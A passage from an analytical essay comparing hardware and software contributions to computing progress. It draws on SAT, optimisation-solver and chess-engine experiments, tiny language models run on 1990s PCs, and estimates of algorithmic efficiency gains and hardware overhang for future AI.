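The combined rows count a problem if at least one of the three solvers solved it. By that count, new software on the old PC tied with old software on the new computer, at 124 problems each. Software had a slight lead in the average per solver, with 94 problems for new solvers on the old PC and 80 for old solvers on the new computer.

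The combined results also show that the split of credit between hardware and software depends on which is changed first. Starting from 87 problems, either change alone adds 37, and the second change then adds another 74. A researcher would therefore credit two thirds of the progress to whichever was changed second.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, dealt with the same problem by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. Here that is

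(37 + 74) / 2 = 55.5 problems

for each factor, an even split. Applied to the average solver instead, the method gives software 55% and hardware 45%.

Together, the hardware and software improvements add 111 solved problems, but their separate gains total only 74. Some of the extra 37 may come from adaptation, and some may come from the choice of problems, if many were too hard for either improvement alone.

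MapleSat19 offers clearer evidence of adaptation. It won the 2019 SAT Race and solved the most problems on the new computer, but on the old PC it solved 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and its heavy tuning for modern hardware. Another solver, Lingeling, showed a similar pattern. On the new computer, its 2011 version solved 177 problems and its 2019 version solved 179, but on the old PC the 2011 version solved 83 and the 2019 version solved 70.

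Hardware gains varied just as much. On the new computer, siege solved more than twice as many problems, but Grasp solved only three more. In one comparison from a side test of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, the new hardware made more difference than the newer search method. A solver using an older method solved 45 problems on the new computer after a program had simplified them, while one using the newer method solved only 31 on the old PC, with or without that step.

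### Limits of the SAT test

Fichte and colleagues wanted to use the oldest computer they could, and borrowed machines dating back to 1995. But modern operating systems and solvers need at least 1 GB of memory, and the Pentium II's cache could work with only 512 MB. They couldn't get a Pentium Pro, so the oldest PC they could include was a Pentium III. It had 1.5 GB of memory, far more than a typical PC of its time. They limited each run to 512 MB because Intel machines rarely had more even around 2002. The limit also kept the 2019 computer from benefiting from its 128 GB, although raising it to 1 GB in a few trials made little difference.

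The choice of problems also mattered. The team rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost every problem in under a second, and rejected many newer problems because they were too large for the old PC. They chose problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012, about midway in time between the two groups of solvers. A tie is less surprising on such a set than on very easy or very hard problems.

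Fichte and colleagues decided against an open contest because developers would tune modern solvers for the old PC and put the old solvers at an unfair disadvantage. Avoiding such tuning suits a comparison of software as people actually wrote it. For chess, Christiano instead wanted the modern program that works best on a tiny computer, which suits an estimate of what the old hardware could have done.

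### Optimisation solvers

Koch and colleagues could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and computers, because the new optimisation solvers wouldn't run on the old 32-bit PC. They measured a hardware gain of about 20 times using an old solver. To measure the software gain, they ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer, comparing the fastest old solver with the fastest new one for each problem.

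They tested linear programs and mixed-integer programs, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Mixed-integer programs are usually much harder than linear ones, because the solver can't just round a fractional answer and may have to search a large tree of possibilities.

On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, software had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. Combined with the 20-fold hardware gain, the total speedups were about 180 times and 1,000 times. Measured in doublings, software accounts for 42% of the progress on linear programs and 57% on mixed-integer ones.

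The software factors include some gains from adapting software to newer hardware, since the new solvers could use up to eight cores while most of the old ones could use only one. Changing the hardware first also means that any gain that needs both the new solver and the new computer counts as software progress.

The gain on individual problems can differ enormously from the average. Koch and colleagues compared old solvers on a Pentium III with new ones on the modern computer for nine mixed-integer problems, and the total gain ranged from 33 times to nearly 44,000 times. The new solvers gained the most where they hardly had to search. On the problem with the largest gain, the new solver needed one node of the search tree, while the old one had needed 28,354.

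### How a time limit can set the answer

The old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in the newest mixed-integer collection within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved 123 of these in under ten minutes each. Such problems don't fit naturally into an average speed-up, because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken.

One common method counts an unsolved problem as if the solver had finished exactly at the time limit. Suppose a new solver takes 10 seconds and an old one never finishes. With a limit of one hour, the speed-up counts as 360 times. With a limit of 24 hours, the same two solvers get a speed-up of 8,640 times. Some researchers also multiply the limit by a penalty of 10 or 100 for each failure. Koch and colleagues calculated the average gain on the collection under different rules:

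| An unsolved problem counts as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 times | 335 times |
| 10 times the limit | 226 times | 1,647 times |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 times | 8,125 times |

The factor of 50 covers only the problems that both generations solved, and the others are counted separately. This avoids arbitrary numbers but understates software progress, because it omits the problems on which software improved most.

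Other choices raise the measured gain from software. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too easy to time properly, which tend to show small gains, and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours, which would have shown no gain. Developers had also tuned recent solvers to the public problem collections used in the comparison, which may make software progress look faster than it is for ordinary users.

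Earlier results for the solver CPLEX show that software gains can be much larger on harder problems. According to Koch and colleagues, one study found an average speedup of 12 times between the 1997 and 2002 versions, and 528 times on problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours.

More computing power would have helped the old solvers with few of the problems they failed to solve. Running them for 24 hours instead of two solved only 14 more problems. Future hardware may help even less, because processors now improve mostly by adding cores. Extra cores let a solver explore more branches of the search tree at once, but they don't reduce the number of branches it has to explore, as better algorithms do.

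### Higher targets favour software

Counted in doublings, software's share of the progress differs widely between these experiments:

| Comparison | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz to Stockfish 8, at the 1995 level | Over 1,000 times | 50 times | Under 36% |
| Linear programs, about 2001 to 2020 | 20 times | 9 times | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, about 2001 to 2020 | 20 times | 50 times | 57% |
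| Stockfish 3 to 13, at the 2021 level | 8 times | 32 times | 63% |

The two chess comparisons cover different periods, so the target level doesn't fully explain the difference between them. The hardware figures also measure different things. The solver tests measure the speed of one core, the 8-fold gain for Stockfish is for all cores together, and Christiano's figure is for the cost of computing.

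Still, software progress tends to look larger on harder tasks within the same field. Grace found this in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. At the 25th percentile of solving times, most types of random problem that had taken less than a second took longer two years later, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds needed on average only 12% of their earlier time. The pattern disappeared at the 75th percentile, and the hardest group had only seven types of problem, so this is weaker evidence than the CPLEX results.

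The measured improvement depends on the target in language models too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. In small training runs, the Transformer reached a modest level of accuracy with 7.9 times less computing and a higher level with 29 times less. The advantage was about 77 times when extrapolated to the amounts of computing developers used in 2017. A researcher who tested the two designs only at the modest level would miss most of the improvement.

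### Which comparison matters for hardware lag

Hardware lag depends on how a later program performs on an old computer. The target is the level that programs reached at the time, such as Kasparov's, so the relevant result for chess is Christiano's factor of 50 and not the 32-fold gain at the level of Stockfish 13. A factor of 50 is worth

ln 50 / ln 1.36 = 12.7 years

at 36% a year, the growth in hippke's table for the early 1990s. If speed doubles every 18 months, the answer is 8.5 years, and at the 26% a year of SPECint it is 17. This range fits the lag of about 12 or 13 years estimated from processor dates. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, since both estimates rely on hippke's experiments with Stockfish 8. The best program of 1995 was also weaker than Kasparov, and a higher target would probably raise the factor.

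Running an old program on a new computer shows how far hardware alone would have taken computer chess if programmers had stopped work, but it can't show when a PC became fast enough for a better program. Rebel's total loss to Stockfish therefore doesn't change the estimated lag.

The factor of 50 also applies only to a rival with a similar PC. Christiano noted that the saving would be much larger in a comparison with Deep Blue.

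## Can neural networks be tested on old machines in the same way?

An old PC can run a small neural network, and a tester can time it much as hammerklavier timed Stockfish on a 486, but somebody has to train the network first. A network's abilities are in its parameters, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. Programmers wrote most of Stockfish 8 by hand, so the computing used to develop it matters much less.

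A network has two hardware lags. The lag for running starts in the first year an ordinary computer could have run the network, because every user needs a machine that can run it. The lag for training starts in the first year any computer could have trained the network, because a single supercomputer is enough.

### A small example

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has published several tiny language models that write children's stories. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. His smallest model has 260,000 parameters, and each takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token:

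operations per token = 2 × 260,000 = 520,000

At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1 MB of memory.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use the same rule. The model's training covered 6.55 billion tokens, counting repeats:

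6 × 260,000 × 6.55 billion = 10^16 operations

That is as much computing as writing 20 billion tokens.

Yeo (2025), a programmer who restores old computers, ran the model on a 66 MHz 486 at 2.08 tokens a second. That is slow but usable, while training at the same rate would take about 300 years. Deep Blue, a supercomputer of 1997, could in principle have done the training in ten days if it had sustained the 11.38 billion operations a second that IBM lists. However, the training stories did not exist then, because much larger language models wrote them. Larger training runs were not feasible, since the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach and colleagues use as a typical budget for 2023 would have taken Deep Blue 36,000 years.

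### Language models on 1990s PCs

EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar test on a Pentium II, which ran at 350 MHz according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. The table adds its results to Yeo's, in tokens per second:

| Computer | Memory | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486DX2, 66 MHz | 32 MB | 2.08 | – | – |
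| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz | 96 MB | 15.3 | 0.43 | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 128 MB | 39.3 | 1.03 | – |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz | 512 MB | 80.0 | 2.35 | 0.89 |
| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz (2004) | 2 GB | 332 | 11.6 | 4.42 |
| Core i5, 1.7 GHz (2020) | 16 GB | 386 | 10.5 | 3.89 |
| Ryzen 5, 3.8 GHz (2024) | 128 GB | 927 | 16.0 | – |

Memory probably explains most of the gaps. Karpathy's file for the 15-million-parameter model is 60.8 MB, and Yeo's program loads the whole file at once, so it can't fit in the 486's 32 MB. The Ryzen has plenty of memory, but a fault that Yeo couldn't identify stopped the larger models from loading.

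These limits depend on how the programmer stores the parameters. Using one byte for each parameter instead of four would shrink the 15-million-parameter model to 15 MB, small enough to fit on Yeo's 486. EXO Labs has hopes for networks whose parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, which need 1.58 bits each. That would shrink the model to 3 MB and replace its multiplications with additions and subtractions. But a network generally has to be trained in that form, so this would mean training a new model.

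The newest machines do worse than expected. Yeo's 2004 laptop beats the 2020 one on the two larger models, and the 2024 desktop is only 24 times as fast as the Pentium II on the smallest model. Yeo compiled the program for DOS, where it runs on one core and makes little use of newer instructions. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing the old machines than for measuring how much hardware has improved since.

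EXO Labs also gives a speed of 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token, for a model with a billion parameters. This estimate, based on a test of part of the model and a measurement of the disk's speed, looks optimistic. Scaling up from the 15-million-parameter model gives about 65 seconds per token for the arithmetic alone, which leaves 43 seconds to read the parameters from disk. At four bytes per parameter, the disk would have to read over 90 MB a second, several times the top speed of a 1990s hard disk. The estimate would be more plausible if the parameters were stored in a more compact format.

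None of these tests measures a hardware lag, because they have no performance target. The smallest model writes mostly grammatical sentences but soon repeats itself and strays from the story. Chess has Kasparov's rating as a target, but nobody has chosen a standard for story-writing and found the year when a program on an ordinary PC first met it.

### The break at the graphics processor

Training the smallest model would take 16 years at the Pentium II's speed, and eight months on Yeo's 2024 desktop with the same program. Karpathy thought it had taken about ten minutes on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for data centres. A GPU performs the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers.

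On these figures the A100 is about 35,000 times as fast as the desktop's processor. Yeo's old-fashioned program accounts for much of the difference, and Karpathy wasn't sure of the ten-minute figure. But nobody could have predicted from a list of ordinary processors when training would become this quick, and SPECint, the best general benchmark for chess, doesn't rate GPUs.

The size of the break also depends on the task. PC Gamer's *Forget megabucks Nvidia GPUs* puts the Pentium II at about 20,000 times slower than a modern GPU, while the training times above give a ratio of over 800,000. A GPU can process thousands of tokens together during training, but when a model generates text, it has to finish each token before starting the next.

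In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke expected more such breaks. If future AI needs a new type of chip, existing computers may be of little use to it, and the hardware overhang will be smaller until manufacturers have made enough of the new chips.

### Leela on a Pentium

The 2020 chess experiment included one neural network, Leela Chess Zero, which learned chess by playing against itself. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Leela reached about 3000 Elo at tournament pace with the computing power of a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much.

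The factor of two is rough, because *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports the same rating for Stockfish 8 on a 300 MHz Pentium II, which is at least three times as fast as a machine with half the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. At 52 points per halving, the discrepancy amounts to about 80 points, so it may only reflect rounding.

The 200 MHz Pentium came out in 1996, and the Swedish list's trend reached 3000 in 2009. That gives Leela a running lag of about 13 years, similar to Stockfish's. This estimate accounts only for speed, because hippke kept a modern PC's memory. The training lag is unknown because nobody has worked out when a computer could first have trained Leela.

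In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke said that Leela gains slightly more strength than traditional programs from extra computing and loses more strength when computing is scarce. If other networks behave the same way, old hardware is less suited to them and the overhang is smaller than Stockfish's results suggest.

Go is a more extreme case. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the Go program KataGo, running on one processor core and barely searching ahead, holds a rank equivalent to about 2300 Elo on an online server. Older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters of computers. The commenter mainly credited new hardware, which had made it practical to train neural networks like KataGo's. On this view, an old PC could have played strong Go decades earlier, but only with parameters that nobody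 could have produced at the time.

### The digit reader of 1989

For training, the closest counterpart to the chess experiments is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through 7,291 small images. Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, and his laptop trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. An A100 GPU was slower than the laptop because training such a small network on one image at a time uses little of a GPU's capacity.

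He then updated the training methods but kept the network about the same size. Errors on 2,007 test images fell from 82 to 32. The biggest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the training images by up to a pixel and training for longer. Together the changes made training take almost four times as long, so the Sun would have needed about 12 days, but reading a digit would have taken no longer than before.

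So a workstation of 1989 could apparently have trained a network that made 60% fewer mistakes. This is a calculation, since Karpathy never ran the new version on a Sun. The original images have been lost, so he used shrunken images from a later collection. He tested every change on the same images, so some of the gain may come from tuning to them.

Training this network took about 500,000 times as much computing as reading one digit, while training the smallest story model took 20 billion times as much as writing one token. In 1989 a machine that could run a network could often train it too, so the two lags would have been similar, but they now differ widely.

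Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. Several more recent ideas did little for a network this small, and he expected further progress to require a larger network and a faster computer.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Researchers have found the same pattern in language models. They measure software progress by how much less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a 2012 standard had fallen 44-fold by 2019. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters often quote such results as a single annual rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for a two- to sixfold improvement per year.

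Gundlach and colleagues found that no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to models of all sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the amount of computing. With other improvements included, the total gain was about 3,360-fold at 2023 computing budgets, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, the amount that Karpathy's smallest model took. They estimate that hardware improves about 32-fold in ten years, so anyone training models that small gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

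The move to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument persuasive but is wary of relying on one study that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

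The dependence on scale may even be stronger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, of 7-fold and 20-fold, in which the gain keeps growing as the amount of computing increases.

Better training text matters as well. Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations each. Better text reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Those factors multiply to 44, but combining the newest design with the newest text gave only a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han think the main value of the newer designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which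 a test at this scale can't measure.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain at the frontier to shared algorithmic progress, while computing there grew nearly 5,000-fold. That is about 3 doublings from shared algorithmic progress and 12 from computing. It also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same capability, so a large part of algorithmic progress is not shared.

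Estimates of the overall rate still differ widely. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, including training methods applied after the main run. Patel and Han estimate 1.57 times a year, but their figure covers only the main run, on small models.

The running lag depends on the computing needed to use a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes the rate at which this falls from an earlier study of the prices of open models. The computing needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, after subtracting hardware improvements. That estimate is based on few models and a short period.

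Developers also get some of this gain through extra training. According to Patel and Han, developers train leading models on up to 100 times more text than would be most efficient for training alone, because this lets a smaller model reach the same ability, and a smaller model costs less to run. Such a network could run on an earlier machine but would have to be trained on a later one.

### From chess to future AI

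*Measuring hardware overhang* concludes that future algorithms will probably use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general, that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger stock of computers. hippke's argument needs four premises, though the article doesn't set them out this way:

1. Later chess programs used old hardware 100 to 1,000 times better than the programs of the time did.
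2. Today's AI software has as much room for improvement as the chess programs of the 1990s had.
3. The improved software will run on today's hardware.
4. Chess is a reasonable guide to AI in general.

The chess factor is probably near or below 100. hippke's own summary gives two orders of magnitude, and Christiano's later figure was 50.

Nobody can directly measure how much today's software could still improve. The 61-fold differences between developers suggest that many of them could do much better with existing methods. But hippke suspected that chess programs for very slow machines were approaching a limit, and guessed that their total gain would stay below a factor of 1,000. Any AI task could have a similar limit.

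Whether new software will run on existing machines depends partly on memory and the type of chip. It is also uncertain how quickly software would improve on a fixed stock of hardware. If most past gains appeared only because developers kept using more computing, progress should be slower. Forethought points out that it could instead be faster, because today's far larger training runs may have opened up improvements that nobody could have noticed on smaller machines.

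The prediction has no date, so it is hard to test. A factor of 50 between 1995 and 2016, when Stockfish 8 came out, is about 20% a year. A hundredfold gain takes 25 years at that pace and four years at 3.2-fold a year.

### Is chess a fair guide?

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that choosing chess biases the result, since people have worked on it for so long and measured it so consistently because progress was slow and steady. AI Impacts found that progress in chess was regular, apart from a jump in 2008. On some other problems, the commenter said, a single paper has reduced the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while on others almost all the progress has come from hardware. To learn anything from chess, one would need a reason to think that future AI lies near it in this range.

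Christiano replied that he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs of that size in problems people already cared about. He also thought that machine learning, like chess programming, advances through many small tricks. He did not claim that chess alone can predict AI, but he argued that if doubling the research doubles performance in several different fields, that is some evidence about neural networks too. He would be more sceptical if such returns turned out to be rare.

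Tadepalli has collected estimates that allow a rough check. They give the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, one study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The ranges overlap, which favours Christiano, but the central estimates still differ enough to matter. At the chess rate, a hundredfold gain (6.6 doublings) takes 8 doublings of research, or about 250 times as much in total, compared with 3.5 doublings, or about 11 times as much, at the rate for language models. So chess may be a cautious guide to how much more research can achieve. Much of the difference in annual pace would then come from the number of people doing the work, since Tadepalli estimates that research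 staff at leading AI companies grows well over twofold a year.

Epoch AI says that some of these estimates assume too slow a rate of software progress, and that nearly all ignore the dependence on scale.

Another commenter objected that for modern game-playing programs, most of what Christiano wanted to measure comes down to training neural networks, which has no counterpart in the older programs. Christiano accepted that improving a network is different work from improving a search, but still expected the returns to be related. His reply answers the objection for research effort but not for hardware lag. Stockfish 8 needed no large training run before it could play on a 486, so the chess result is evidence only about running a finished AI on existing machines. The computing needed to train it has to be estimated separately.
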